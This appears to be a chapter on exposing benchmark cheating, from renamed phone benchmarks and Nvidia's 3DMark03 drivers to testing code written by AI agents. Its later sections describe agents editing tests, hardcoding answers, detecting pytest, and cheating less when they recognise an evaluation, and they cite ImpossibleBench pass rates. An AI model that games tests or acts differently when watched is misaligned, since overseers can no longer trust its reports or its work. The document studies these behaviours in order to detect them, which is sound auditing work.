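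John Poole, the developer of Geekbench, made a copy of the benchmark with a different package name and some replaced text, then ran both versions on Huawei's P20 Pro. The copy's single-core score was 6.5% lower and its multi-core score 16.7% lower, according to PC Perspective's *Huawei Kirin cheating extends to Geekbench P20 Pro tested* (2018). Reports of renaming tests often differ in which score they use as the base for percentages. When the copy scores 16.7% lower than the original, the original scores 20% higher than the copy, so Poole's multi-core result matches the one for Samsung's phone.

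Huawei gave several explanations. Its software chief, Wang Chenglu, told Frumusanu and Cutress that Chinese competitors were publishing unrealistic scores and that Huawei could not stay silent. A joint statement with UL attributed the phones' behaviour to artificial intelligence that allocates resources as needed, an explanation PC Perspective called "at best naïve". Another statement, published by Android Authority (2018), came close to an admission by describing software that switches to a "Performance Mode" once it "recognizes a benchmarking application". Huawei promised to let users turn on this mode themselves.

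A similar case arose in April 2026 with Nubia's REDMAGIC 11 Pro gaming phone. A Japanese YouTube channel, Saityo, had found a large gap between the phone's results in 3DMark and in a disguised copy. UL Solutions then tested the phone and measured scores up to 24% higher in the public app than in its own renamed version. The phone switched to its faster mode by default when it detected 3DMark, and UL could not find a way to turn this off.

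The extra speed made the phone hotter. Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026) reported that in Saityo's test, the phone reached 55 °C and failed to complete the ordinary stress test. Its peak temperature was 15 degrees lower when it ran the disguised copy.

Nubia said that the phone "dynamically assesses application load in real time", but that cannot explain a gap between two copies of the benchmark that impose the same load. Its other defence, that it regards a benchmark as a measure of the device's potential, is more reasonable. The faster mode resembled the phone's "Diablo Mode", which owners can select, so the speed was probably available to anyone willing to accept the heat. But the owner had not selected it when 3DMark ran, and readers would have compared the score with those of phones in their normal modes.

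### A difference does not reveal the motive

FurMark stress-tests graphics cards by drawing fur. In 2008, according to TechPowerUp, the website Expreview got low scores with AMD's Catalyst 8.8 driver and much higher ones after renaming the program's file. FurMark's developer repeated the test and scored 2,234 with the file named "FurMark.exe" and 4,383 with it named "ati.exe", according to Geeks3D's *FurMark, Catalyst 8.8 and HIS Radeon HD 4850*.

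Here, running FurMark under its own name nearly halved the score, so AMD was clearly not trying to win a speed comparison. Some cards in that series had overheated or crashed when running FurMark. A year later, AMD confirmed that the slowdown was deliberate, saying that such programs damage cards and don't represent real applications (Geeks3D, *FurMark Slowdown by Catalyst Graphics Drivers is INtentional!*, 2009).

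FurMark's developer was not satisfied. The developer's own card had run the program for hours at more than 90 °C without trouble, which suggested that only some manufacturers' cards were faulty. A game might also one day impose a similar load. TechPowerUp noted that passing the test with a low score looked better for AMD than failing it. Protecting the cards and protecting AMD's reputation are both plausible motives, and the renaming experiment would give the same result for either.

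One experiment changed the processor's name instead of the benchmark's. Programs can read the maker's name from a processor, and VIA, a small competitor of Intel and AMD, sold a processor called the Nano that let its owner change that name. In 2008 Ars Technica ran the memory test of PCMark 2005, another Futuremark benchmark, on a Nano under all three makers' names. The score was 10% higher under AMD's name than under VIA's, and 47% higher under Intel's, according to javy_tahu's *PCMark Memory Benchmark Favors GenuineIntel*.

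The processor was the same throughout, so the code that reacted to the name was in the benchmark itself. According to the Ars Technica review, which a commenter quoted, one possible explanation was careless programming. PCMark may have chosen between faster and slower instructions by the maker's name instead of checking which ones the processor supported. But the review also gave a reason to doubt that this was the full explanation. AMD's processors had supported some of the faster instructions well before 2005, yet the AMD name brought a much smaller gain than Intel's.

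A later test of the mathematics program Matlab went further and traced the difference to its cause. *Preliminary test results for Matlab* used another Nano and averaged ten measurements under each name. The time for one matrix calculation fell from 0.724 under VIA's name to 0.320 under AMD's and 0.316 under Intel's. A Fourier transform became faster only under Intel's name.

The cause was mostly two configuration files that set which math library Matlab used on Intel and AMD processors. VIA processors were not listed and got a slow default. When the tester edited one file to give the Nano Intel's library, the matrix calculation took 0.316 under VIA's name as well. That points to an oversight by Matlab's developers. Name checks can also stop software from working at all. The Tech Report found that 64-bit Windows would not install on a Nano because the installer checked for Intel's or AMD's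 name.

### When both copies score the same

AMD's treatment of FurMark also shows how renaming can fail. With early versions of the driver, users could restore full speed by renaming the program or switching off a driver setting called Catalyst A.I. Geeks3D's *Catalyst 9.8 and 9.9 Improve Protection Against FurMark* (2009) reports that neither method worked from version 9.8. The card scored about 2,580 whether the setting was on or off, compared with 4,021 with the setting off in previous versions.

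A tester who started with version 9.8 and tried only renaming would have found two equal scores and could have concluded that the driver wasn't recognising the benchmark. FurMark's developer knew something was wrong because the same card had been much faster before. The developer suspected that the driver now recognised the program's graphics commands. Checking for that kind of trigger requires small changes to the test itself.

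Equal scores can also come from a faulty comparison. One user wrote on the TechPowerUp forum that renaming FurMark made no difference on a Radeon HD 4850 with Catalyst 8.8, and dismissed the reports as false. FurMark's developer, using the same card model and driver version, had found that renaming almost doubled the score. The user may have had Catalyst A.I. switched off, in which case both copies would have run at full speed. Testers should therefore use the product's default settings, or at least record any changes.

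### Renaming the harness around an agent's code

A function written by an agent doesn't receive a benchmark's name, but it can often find other signs that it is being tested. When pytest runs a Python test, it loads its own code into the same process and sets an environment variable (a named value that programs can read) called `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST`. Test files and functions usually have names beginning with "test", and Python code can inspect the chain of calls to see which file and function called it. The name of the working folder or user account may be another clue.

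The tester can change these features in steps. The first is to rename the test files and functions, and configure pytest to accept the new names. The next is to delete the environment variable before each call. The last is to leave pytest out altogether and call the function from an ordinary program:

```python
# quote.py
from parcel import price

for kg in (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30):
    print(kg, float(price(kg)))
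```

For a 5 kg parcel, which should cost 11.5, the three versions of the parcel function return these prices:

| How the tester runs the function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests in pytest | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Renamed test files and functions in pytest | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| The same, with the environment variable deleted | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary program without pytest | 11.5 | 20 | 11.5 |

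Renaming the tests, the direct equivalent of turning Quake into Quack, misses version B, which is triggered by the presence of pytest in memory. In the ordinary program, all six prices change to 20, which exposes version B at once.

Versions A and C pass every comparison. Version A receives the same weight in both runs and looks up the same table entry, and version C has no trigger to remove. Testing more weights would not expose them if the tester only compares the two runs, because A and C each return the same wrong prices inside and outside pytest.

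An advantage of the comparison is that the tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. A tester could run version B on thousands of random weights and find the trigger without knowing what any parcel should cost. This is useful for large programs, where working out the right output for each input may take a lot of work.

Changing one feature at a time is risky if the code has several triggers. Suppose that version B used this condition:

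```python
if "pytest" in sys.modules or "PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST" in os.environ:
```

The code shows its other behaviour only when the variable is unset and pytest is not loaded. Deleting the variable while pytest is loaded makes no difference, nor does calling the function from an ordinary program with the variable still set. It is therefore better to remove every known sign of the test first and, if the outputs change, restore the signs one by one to find out which matter.

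The tester has to allow for noise when comparing speed scores, but even one changed output value can be decisive if the program normally gives the same output each time. Some programs use random numbers or include the current time in their results. The tester can find such variation by running the code twice under the same conditions, then hold the random numbers and the clock constant for both runs.

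The tester also has to compare the results in a way the agent's code can't affect. The `Price` class in the previous section makes every price equal to every other, so if both runs returned `Price` objects and the tester compared them with `==`, they would match whatever the prices were. The tester can avoid this by converting the results to plain numbers, writing them to two files and comparing the files in a separate program. This still would not expose the original example with `Price(0)`, which returns 0 in both runs.

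In a larger project, the tests may depend on pytest to prepare data or start other programs, so the tester can't run them without it. The tester can instead record the inputs and outputs of the agent's functions during a normal test run. An ordinary program can then make the same calls in a new process and compare the results with the recording. If a function uses a database or files, the tester has to restore them to their original state before the second run.

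Renaming can also expose some forms of harness tampering. Code that replaces a timing function or edits a test file must first find it, and may look for it by name or location. If the tester moves the harness to another folder and renames its functions, the tampering may fail, causing an error or a sudden drop in the score. But a program that searches the whole disk for anything resembling a test could still find the harness.

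As with FurMark and Matlab, a difference may have an acceptable reason. Programmers often write code to use a trial database during tests, or to avoid sending real emails or charging real cards. The company would probably be glad if the parcel function skipped the payment during a test but calculated the same price. Version B, however, changes the calculation that the tests are supposed to check, and no such purpose could justify that. An auditor who finds a difference therefore has to look at what changed before calling it a shortcut.

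### Disguising the task from the agent

None of these steps can detect an aware author, because they all take place after the agent has finished. Suppose an agent includes the surcharge for heavy parcels when the job looks like real work, but omits it when it sees tests that never check for it. The company then gets version C, and renaming the tests afterwards won't restore the surcharge.

To detect this, the tester has to vary what the agent sees before it starts. One group of runs might use a folder called "benchmark" and instructions that mention an evaluation, while the other uses the names and instructions of an ordinary company project. The task, tools and available tests have to be the same in both groups, whereas the available tests differed in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

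This comparison needs many more runs than the comparison of finished code. One run inside pytest and one outside can expose version B, but an agent's programs vary from run to run, so the tester has to compare how often each group contains a shortcut.

A tester would need about 34 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one peralice found in Fable 5.2 (34% against 7%), and about 2,400 runs in each group to have the same chance of detecting the four-point change in Fable 5.1. Both figures come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

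A benchmark is also harder to disguise from an agent than from a phone. Changing a package name was enough to get past Samsung's and Huawei's software, but an agent reads the whole task and may recognise a well-known project or a published bug even if every file is renamed. It may also guess that it is in a benchmark, as one of the models in Gui's experiment did. So if the two groups produce the same number of shortcuts, the cue may have had no effect, or the agent may have recognised the test in both.

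## Small alterations to the test

Renaming a benchmark does not change its contents, so it cannot expose a driver that recognises the benchmark by a shader or its loading screen. To find such a trigger, the tester has to change the contents without changing the work. In the notation R(x, z), x is still the work, and z is now a detail of how the test expresses it, such as the order of two fields in a record. An artifact that only does the work should give the same result for every z.

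### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

The benchmark 3DMark03 played a fixed set of scenes in which the camera always followed the same path. Companies that paid to join Futuremark's beta programme also received a developer version, which ran the same tests but let the user move the camera freely. In 2003 some members noticed that Nvidia's cards drew parts of the scenes strangely from other viewpoints, and Futuremark investigated.

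The sky in the fourth game test looked complete from the standard camera path, but from elsewhere it stopped abruptly just outside the standard view. Nvidia's driver had recognised a shader that helps to draw the sky and had added two clipping planes, boundaries beyond which the card draws nothing. The planes never moved, so whoever placed them must have known in advance where the camera would point.

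A graphics card normally erases the old frame from its memory before it draws a new one. Skipping this step saves time but smears the stars when the camera shows outer space. In the second game test, Nvidia's driver therefore erased the frame only when the standard camera showed space. If a tester kept the free camera outside the spaceship for the whole test, the smearing switched on and off depending on what the standard camera would have shown.

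Futuremark identified eight such detections:

| What the driver recognised | What it did |
|---|---|
| Loading screen | Skipped erasing the frame |
| Game test 1, a vertex shader | Unknown, but the frame rate fell when Futuremark prevented the detection |
| Game test 2, a vertex shader | Erased the frame only when the standard camera showed space |
| Game test 3, a vertex shader | Skipped erasing the frame |
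| Game test 4, the sky's vertex shader | Added the two clipping planes |
| Game test 4, the water's pixel shader | Apparently substituted a faster shader with a similar picture |
| Game test 4, the sky's pixel shader | Apparently did the same for the sky |
| Feature tests, vertex and pixel shaders | Unknown, but speed in one test more than halved when Futuremark prevented the detection |

Futuremark found the substituted shaders, which the free camera could not reveal, by comparing Nvidia's images with those from other cards and a reference program. Nvidia's images looked slightly different.

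To stop the detections, Futuremark mostly needed only trivial edits to the shaders, such as swapping two registers. A register is a small storage slot that holds a number during a calculation. In simplified notation, a swap looks like this:

```
# Original              # Registers swapped
r0 = light * colour     r1 = light * colour
r1 = r0 + glow          r0 = r1 + glow
output = r1             output = r0
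```

Both versions do the same multiplication and addition and produce the same colour, but a driver that compares the shader with a stored copy will no longer find a match.

Futuremark put its edits into a new build of the benchmark. Nvidia's GeForceFX 5900 Ultra scored 5,806 on the old build and 4,679 on the new one, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1% because it divided the difference of 1,127 by the lower score, which gives how much too high the old score was.

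The edits might have made the benchmark more demanding for every card, so Futuremark also ran both builds on an ATI Radeon 9800 Pro. Its score fell by only 1.9%, within Futuremark's 3% margin of error. Almost all of this drop came from an 8.2% difference in the fourth game test, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver was recognising that test too. ATI's card was therefore an imperfect control, but it was good enough because its results in the other tests barely changed, which showed that the new build was not more demanding in general. ATI's result is also a reason to compare each part of a benchmark separately, since anyone who looked only at the total would have put the 1.9% drop down to chance.

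Futuremark could edit the shaders because it owned the source code. It argued that special-casing in a game's own benchmark is much harder to prove, since outsiders would need the game's source code, which few developers want to share. Futuremark acknowledged that a later driver might recognise the new build.

### Intel's tool and a new version of Geekbench

Intel's Binary Optimization Tool has a more sensitive trigger than a match on one shader. Because the trigger is the program file's checksum, changing a single byte should be enough to prevent recognition. In 2026 Primate Labs ran two versions of Geekbench on the same laptop with the tool off and on. Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel’s Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores* gives the results:

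| Version and score | Tool off | Tool on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3, single-core | 2,955 | 3,119 | +5.5% |
| 6.3, multi-core | 16,786 | 17,705 | +5.5% |
| 6.7, single-core | 2,938 | 2,937 | 0.0% |
| 6.7, multi-core | 16,892 | 17,045 | +0.9% |

Some workloads in version 6.3 gained much more than the total score. Tom's Hardware reported gains of 24.6% for object removal and 28.5% for HDR image processing, while several other workloads gained nothing.

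A new version of a benchmark is a bigger change than a register swap and might include different workloads. Different workloads are unlikely to explain the lost gain, however, because the scores with the tool off differ by only about 0.6% between the two versions. Tom's Hardware suggested that Intel had not yet prepared tuned code for version 6.7. If so, an update to the tool could restore the gain, and a tester would have to alter the benchmark again.

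The speed-up disappeared much as Nvidia's did, but Nvidia's driver had left out part of the drawing. According to TweakTown's *Intel's new iBOT utility triggers benchmark validity warnings*, Intel says it studies selected applications in its laboratories and reorganises inefficient sequences of instructions without skipping any. The tool does more than reorganise them. In 100 runs of the HDR workload, the number of scalar instructions, which process one number at a time, fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion. But vectorising should have this effect, since one vector instruction does the same calculations as several scalar ones.

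A small alteration to the test can show that a speed-up depends on the test's exact form, but not whether the artifact still does all the work, so it cannot distinguish Intel's case from Nvidia's. To do that, the tester has to compare the outputs, as Futuremark did with its pictures.

Intel was also open about what it was doing. HotHardware reported that Intel's guide for reviewers explained the support for Geekbench, and that users have to open an "Advanced" view to switch it on. This openness is a good defence against the charge of deceiving the person who runs the benchmark, but a weaker one for people who see the score later. In March, Primate Labs could not tell which results used the tool, so it put a warning on every result from a processor that supported the tool.

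### Internet Explorer 9 and the unused loop

A trivial edit can also defeat an optimisation that has an innocent explanation, as an earlier dispute over the SunSpider benchmark shows. The browser project WebKit made SunSpider to test JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. In November 2010 Microsoft released a preview of Internet Explorer 9 and published SunSpider results that put the preview ahead of every other browser.

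Rob Sayre, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the competing browser Firefox, noticed that Internet Explorer finished one of the tests, math-cordic, at least ten times faster than any other browser. He made two variations of the test, one adding the statement `true;` and the other adding `return;`. Neither addition was supposed to affect the calculation, and in a post that LiveSide quoted, Sayre wrote that all three versions should take about the same time. Internet Explorer took 1.0 millisecond on the original and about 20 times as long on the variations, according to SlashGear's *IE9 SunSpider Oddness Prompts Microsoft Benchmark-Gaming Rumors*. Chrome and Opera gave consistent results on all three.

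Microsoft replied in an update to Microsoft's *HTML5, and Real World Site Performance* that the browser was using dead code elimination, a standard technique that removes code with no effect on the program. Math-cordic spends its time approximating a sine and a cosine and then does nothing with them. The parcel function can illustrate the same situation:

```python
for kg in weights:
    price(kg)
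```

This loop calculates every price and throws it away. If a compiler can prove that `price` has no other effect, it may delete the loop without changing the program's output.

Microsoft was right that the benchmark's main function was dead code, as Stachowiak (2011) agreed in the note to *Changeset 90317*. In 2011 the WebKit project rewrote the test so that it returned its result and added the results together. A programmer working on dead code elimination for Mozilla's engine told WebKit that four other SunSpider tests also never used the values they computed.

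But the loop is just as useless with `true;` added, so dead code elimination does not by itself explain why the speed-up vanished. Internet Explorer's version of the technique must have been easy to defeat. Microsoft said that the browser performed only a small set of these optimisations, because analysing code takes time and can make a real website less responsive. Sayre replied that the set was curious, because it covered the operators that appear in math-cordic but left out multiplication and division, which are slower and so more worth removing. Sayre concluded that Microsoft had apparently tested the optimisation only on SunSpider (Softpedia, 2010).

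Sayre worked for a competitor, but others could easily check the claim about operators. On this evidence, Microsoft had probably built a real but narrow optimisation with SunSpider in mind, rather than storing an answer for one test. A tester could also make the opposite edit, keeping the feature that supposedly explains the speed-up and replacing everything else. If Microsoft's account was right, new programs with unused loops should have run faster too, even if they had nothing else in common with math-cordic.

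A trivial edit to a speed test may change the result even when the product isn't cheating, because compilers often optimise one way of writing a calculation and miss another. The tester should therefore try several different edits and run them on other products as a control, as both Futuremark and Sayre did. A wrong answer after a trivial edit is harder to explain innocently. For example, a correct pricing program should charge the same price when the order form is rearranged.

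### Rewriting the inputs to an agent's code

For code that an agent has written, the tester can reorder the tests, rename variables or reformat the inputs. Each of these edits exposes a different kind of shortcut. Reordering the tests catches code that depends on the sequence of calls. This version of the parcel function ignores the weight altogether:

```python
answers = iter([5.5, 7, 11.5, 19, 34, 49])
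def price(kg):
    return next(answers)
```

The function passes the company's six tests in their original order. If the tester starts with the 30 kg parcel, it returns 5.5 instead of 49.

Reformatting helps when the code receives text. Suppose the company sends each order as a record in JSON, a common text format, and the agent stores the answers under the exact text of the test orders:

```python
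answers = {'{"kg": 5, "to": "Leeds"}': 11.5}   # and five more
def price_order(text):
    return answers.get(text, 0)
```

The order of JSON fields and the spaces between them don't affect the meaning. The tester can therefore send `{"to": "Leeds", "kg": 5}` and still require a price of 11.5. A function that reads the weight and calculates the price returns 11.5, while this one returns 0.

Renaming variables is a useful alteration when the agent's program reads other programs, as a compiler does. If the tester changes `total` to `amount` throughout a test program, a correct compiler will still produce a program that behaves the same way. A compiler that stores the expected results under a checksum of the source code will fail to find them, because renaming changes the checksum. This is the closest equivalent of Futuremark's register swap.

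None of these edits exposes version A, B or C of the parcel function. Version A looks up its answers by weight, and any edit that preserves the meaning of the input also preserves the weight. Even writing 5 as 5.0 makes no difference, because Python treats the two as the same number in a lookup. Version B still detects pytest, and version C still applies its incomplete rule. To expose A or C, the tester has to try other weights, which goes beyond altering the existing tests.

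Edits are more useful against the version of `fast_prices` that stored its output under the memory address of the list. A copy of the list contains the same weights at a different address, so the tester can give the function a new copy for every timed run:

```python
copies = [list(weights) for _ in range(100)]
for c in copies:
    fast_prices(c)
```

The function now has to do the slow calculation each time, and the false speed-up disappears. The tester needs to make all the copies first, because if each copy is created and discarded in turn, Python may put the new copy at the address of the previous one. The function will then return its stored answer.

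A tester can also edit the task before the agent begins. If a task comes from a public project, the tester might rename the project's functions and variables and see whether agents solve the task less often. If they do, they may have been remembering the published fix. But names also help programmers understand code, so the new names have to be as informative as the old ones. Otherwise an honest agent will do worse too.

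### Tests that contradict the instructions

Another kind of edit deliberately makes a test wrong. Suppose the company tells the agent to charge 4 plus 1.5 per kilogram but changes the required price of a 5 kg parcel from 11.5 to 12.5. A correct function now fails. An agent that cares more about passing might write this:

```python
def price(kg):
    if kg == 5:
        return 12.5
    cost = 4 + 1.5 * kg
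    if kg > 30:
        cost += 10
    return cost
```

Passing the altered test reveals the shortcut, so the tester no longer has to search the code for a trigger. But the method works only if the agent sees the altered test while writing the code. The finished versions A, B and C all return 11.5 for a 5 kg parcel during a test, so they fail the altered test just as a correct function does.

*IMPOSSIBLEBENCH*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, applied this idea to two existing benchmarks, using 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real bugs in larger projects from SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for each task in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one required answer, as in the parcel example. The "conflicting" version keeps the test with the correct answer and adds one that requires a different answer for the same input, so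 no ordinary function can pass both.

The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them on the original fix and on the unrepaired code, and removed any that either version passed. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which had no standard solutions. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts, with feedback on failures. The main experiments used a strict prompt. On the short problems, for example, the researchers told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

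The researchers tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks, Sonnet 3.7 70%, Opus 4.1 54%, Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems (three of 103). A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it was measured on.

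More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. This may seem to conflict with Gui's finding that agents began searching for the published fix when they got stuck. The researchers suggest that models may cheat less on difficult tasks because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the project, and a difficult task leaves less time for it.

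The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once created a type of error code that counted as equal to any text, like the `Price` class that equals every number. Sonnet 3.7 once added a counter so that the second of two identical calls would return a different database name. A tester who only protects the test files would stop most of the Claude models' cheating but much less of GPT-5's.

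Prompt wording greatly affected results on the short problems. On the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strict one. Under the loosest prompt, the model was supposed to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so it is debatable whether a pass under that prompt is cheating. A pass under the strict prompt is much clearer evidence of cheating, because the agent had permission to stop.

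Prompts mattered less on the larger projects. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one, while Opus 4.1 cheated on 55% and 50%. With 349 tasks in each condition, Opus 4.1's five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Letting agents end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help reduced cheating more in some models than in others. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1 improved much less. Across all models, allowing repeated attempts raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made agents worse at the ordinary tasks.

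*IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* covers only Python and two benchmarks, and it acknowledges that the language model that wrote the altered tests may have made mistakes. Its central premise, that every pass is a cheat, is also slightly too strong. One task asked for a database setting to use its new name instead of an outdated one, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct code. After the test failed, it reversed the priority and justified this as compatibility with older programs. The researchers could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. In real projects, the written instructions are sometimes out of date and the tests are right, so following a test is not always a sign of bad faith.

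The method also misses omissions. An agent may leave out the surcharge for heavy parcels because no test covers it. Its code will still fail the altered 5 kg test, and the agent will look honest unless it adds a special case for that weight.

Newer models still pass impossible tasks, as Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview showed. But Anthropic used its own tasks and instructions, so comparing these results with the 2025 figures cannot show whether models have improved. Future comparisons may be even harder, because a blatant contradiction is a clue that the agent is being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated far less on one honeypot when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. A model could stop and report an impossible test that it recognises as a trap, yet still write a special case when an ordinary test in a real project is wrong.

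## Fresh inputs and hidden tests

Renaming a benchmark or editing its form leaves the work unchanged, so neither exposes versions A and C of the parcel function. To expose them, the tester has to change the work itself, which means trying a new x in R(x, z). This tests whether the artifact can do the general job, even if it recognises the test. Futuremark's free camera similarly made Nvidia's driver draw views that the standard test never showed.

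New inputs are harder to use than new names. Two different parcels should usually have different prices, so a difference between two results no longer proves that something is wrong. The tester needs another way to tell which results are right.

### Values that arrive at run time

CoreMark is a small speed test for processor cores that EEMBC, an industry body for benchmarks of embedded processors, published in 2009. Its designers had to deal with compilers that do part of the work before the timing starts. If a program contains every value it needs, a compiler may be able to calculate the answer while translating the program and keep only the result:

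```python
print(price(5))                # a compiler could turn this into print(11.5)
print(price(float(input())))   # nobody knows the weight until the program runs
```

CoreMark therefore makes every calculation depend on values that the program receives only when it runs, according to Gal-On and Levy's *Exploring CoreMark*. Three numbers called seeds determine the contents of the lists, matrices and text that the program processes. At the end, the program prints checksums of its results. Because this output depends on the calculations, a compiler can't delete them as useless, as it could in SunSpider's math-cordic test.

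EEMBC's rules require correct results for two sets of seeds, one for the score (0, 0 and 102) and one for validation (13,333, 13,333 and 102). Some compilers use a trial run to find the parts of a program that are used most, then optimise those parts. The trial run must use a third set of seeds (8, 8 and 8) and a smaller block of data, so that the compiler doesn't tune the program on the data that produces the score.

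All of these seeds are fixed and public. EEMBC says it aims only for "controlled data that cannot be precomputed at compile time", not for random data. Using such data stops an ordinary compiler from computing the results in advance, but a dishonest one could recognise CoreMark's source code and store the checksums for the published seeds.

A tester who suspects this can choose new seeds, but the program has no stored checksums for them. According to a comment in the source file *core_main.c*, the program tests its output "if the seeds are known". The tester can get the right checksums by running the same seeds on another machine, or with the compiler's optimisations switched off.

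### Repeated and unseen queries in MLPerf

MLPerf Inference measures how fast computer systems run trained AI models, such as image classifiers. A program called the load generator picks samples from a public data set, sends them to the system and times the answers. A seed determines the samples and their order.

MLPerf (2019) banned special-casing, storing answers, and building any information about the data set into the system in its first-round rules. It planned to announce the random seed only a week before results were due, which would leave little time to tune a system for one particular sequence.

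The paper *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes four checks on whether a system follows these rules:

- Replace the official seed with others and measure the speed again. A system tuned to the official sequence will slow down.
- Send one set of queries without repeated samples and another with repeats. A system that stores its answers will be much faster on the repeats.
- Record a random selection of answers during the timed run and compare them with those from a separate accuracy run. The load generator normally doesn't check answers while it measures speed, so a system could otherwise return nonsense quickly.
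- Replace the whole data set and compare both speed and accuracy.

Storing answers can save a system most of its work. Under the 2019 rules, one type of run used at least 24,576 samples. If the load generator drew them from a library of 1,024 images, a system that stored its answers would process each image at most once and skip at least 95.8% of the work. Its measured speed would be misleading, as it was for the `fast_prices` function that returned its stored output.

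Checking answers during the timed run would also help catch the empty replays that Lin and colleagues found, in which an agent's kernel did its work once and then did nothing on later runs. If each timed run has a new input, the output left over from the first run will be wrong.

An auditor can also change the model instead of the data. Jiang (2022), in *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, suggests removing a layer from the model or adding an arbitrary connection. A system that runs the model should then give bad answers at about the same speed, while one that returns stored answers would stay accurate. A tester can apply the same idea to the parcel function by changing the rate in the code from 1.5 to 2. This raises version C's prices, but it can't be done to version A because that version contains no rate.

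MLPerf's later instructions require companies to run compliance tests on their own systems and submit the records. To start a test, the company puts a file called `audit.config` in the folder from which it runs the benchmark. A system built to cheat could check for this file and follow the rules only when it is present, just as version B checks for pytest. MLPerf describes the tests as a complement to outside audits. This is sensible because an outside auditor can test the system on new data without leaving such a file.

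In the first round, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 results from the division with the strictest rules, and MLPerf released 166. The examples in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* include missed accuracy targets and response times that were too long. These look more like mistakes than attempts to cheat, but they would still have made the published scores wrong.

### How many inputs to try

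Suppose that a fault affects a share p of all inputs. One random input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Version C omits the surcharge above 30 kg. If the tester picks weights evenly between 0 and 40 kg, a quarter of them are above 30, so p is 0.25 and ten weights find the fault 94% of the time. Rarer faults need many more:

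| Share of inputs affected | Chance that ten inputs find the fault | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 11 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

If a fault affects a small fraction p of inputs, a tester needs about 3/p random inputs for a 95% chance of triggering it. So if 300 random inputs all give correct results, the tester can be fairly confident that any remaining fault affects no more than about 1% of inputs.

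That percentage depends on how the tester chooses the inputs. If only one in a hundred of the company's real parcels weighs more than 30 kg, the tester needs a random sample of 299 parcels from past orders, instead of 11, to have a 95% chance of finding version C's fault. Evenly spread weights are therefore better for finding this fault, though real orders give a better estimate of how many customers would pay the wrong price.

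Reading the instructions is more efficient than either. They mention a limit of 30 kg, so the tester should try a parcel just above it. At 31 kg the correct price is 60.5 but version C charges 50.5, so this one weight reveals a fault that would take eleven random weights to find. Random inputs are still useful for finding faults at values the instructions give no reason to try.

Version A is wrong for every weight outside its table, so almost any new weight exposes it. For version B, p is zero while pytest is loaded, so the tester has to try the new weights from a program that doesn't load pytest.

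The new inputs also must be unpredictable to whoever writes the code. A test file that generates "random" weights from a fixed seed produces the same weights each time, and an agent that can read the file can store the answers. The tester can prevent this by choosing the seed after the agent has finished.

### Where the right answers come from

For the parcel function, a person can work out a few new prices by hand. This soon becomes impractical for a database or a compiler, and the tester may need thousands of inputs to find a rare fault. Property-based testing gets round the problem by checking a rule that all correct results must satisfy. For example, a heavier parcel should always cost more than a lighter one:

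```python
import random
for _ in range(300):
    a, b = sorted(random.uniform(0, 40) for _ in range(2))
    assert price(a) < price(b)
```

If the tester runs this outside pytest, version A fails because it returns 0 for both parcels, and version B fails because it returns 20 for both. Version B would have passed every time under a weaker rule that required only that the heavier parcel not be cheaper. Version C passes even the stricter rule because its prices rise with weight. A rule about the surcharge would catch it, but anyone who thinks of writing that rule could test a 31 kg parcel instead.

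Properties are more useful when a task has a natural one. For instance, a program that reads and writes JSON should write any record and read the same one back. Yao and colleagues, whose audit of agents' code found many faulty solutions, tell their auditing agent to test such code on random inputs and reduce each failure to the smallest example that still fails. A short example makes it easier to see what went wrong.

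Differential testing gives the same inputs to two programs and compares their outputs. It suits optimisation tasks particularly well because the slow program the agent must speed up already produces the right answers. The tester can compare `fast_prices` with `slow_prices` on any number of new lists. Comparing CoreMark's checksums across compilers works the same way.

When no trusted program exists, comparing solutions by several agents can miss errors, because agents often make the same mistakes. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which all 30 of the solutions they audited interpreted an unclear instruction one way and the official solution interpreted it another way. Comparing the 30 with one another would have shown no disagreement on this point.

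Disagreement with a trusted program doesn't always reveal a fault either. The parcel company's instructions don't cover negative weights. The correct version shown earlier returns 2.5 for a parcel of −1 kg, while another program might sensibly report an error. An earlier tool, PatchDiff, compared agents' bug fixes with the official ones. Yao and colleagues report that human reviewers could confirm as wrong only 28.6% of the differing fixes they examined. The reviewers could not judge most of the others either way.

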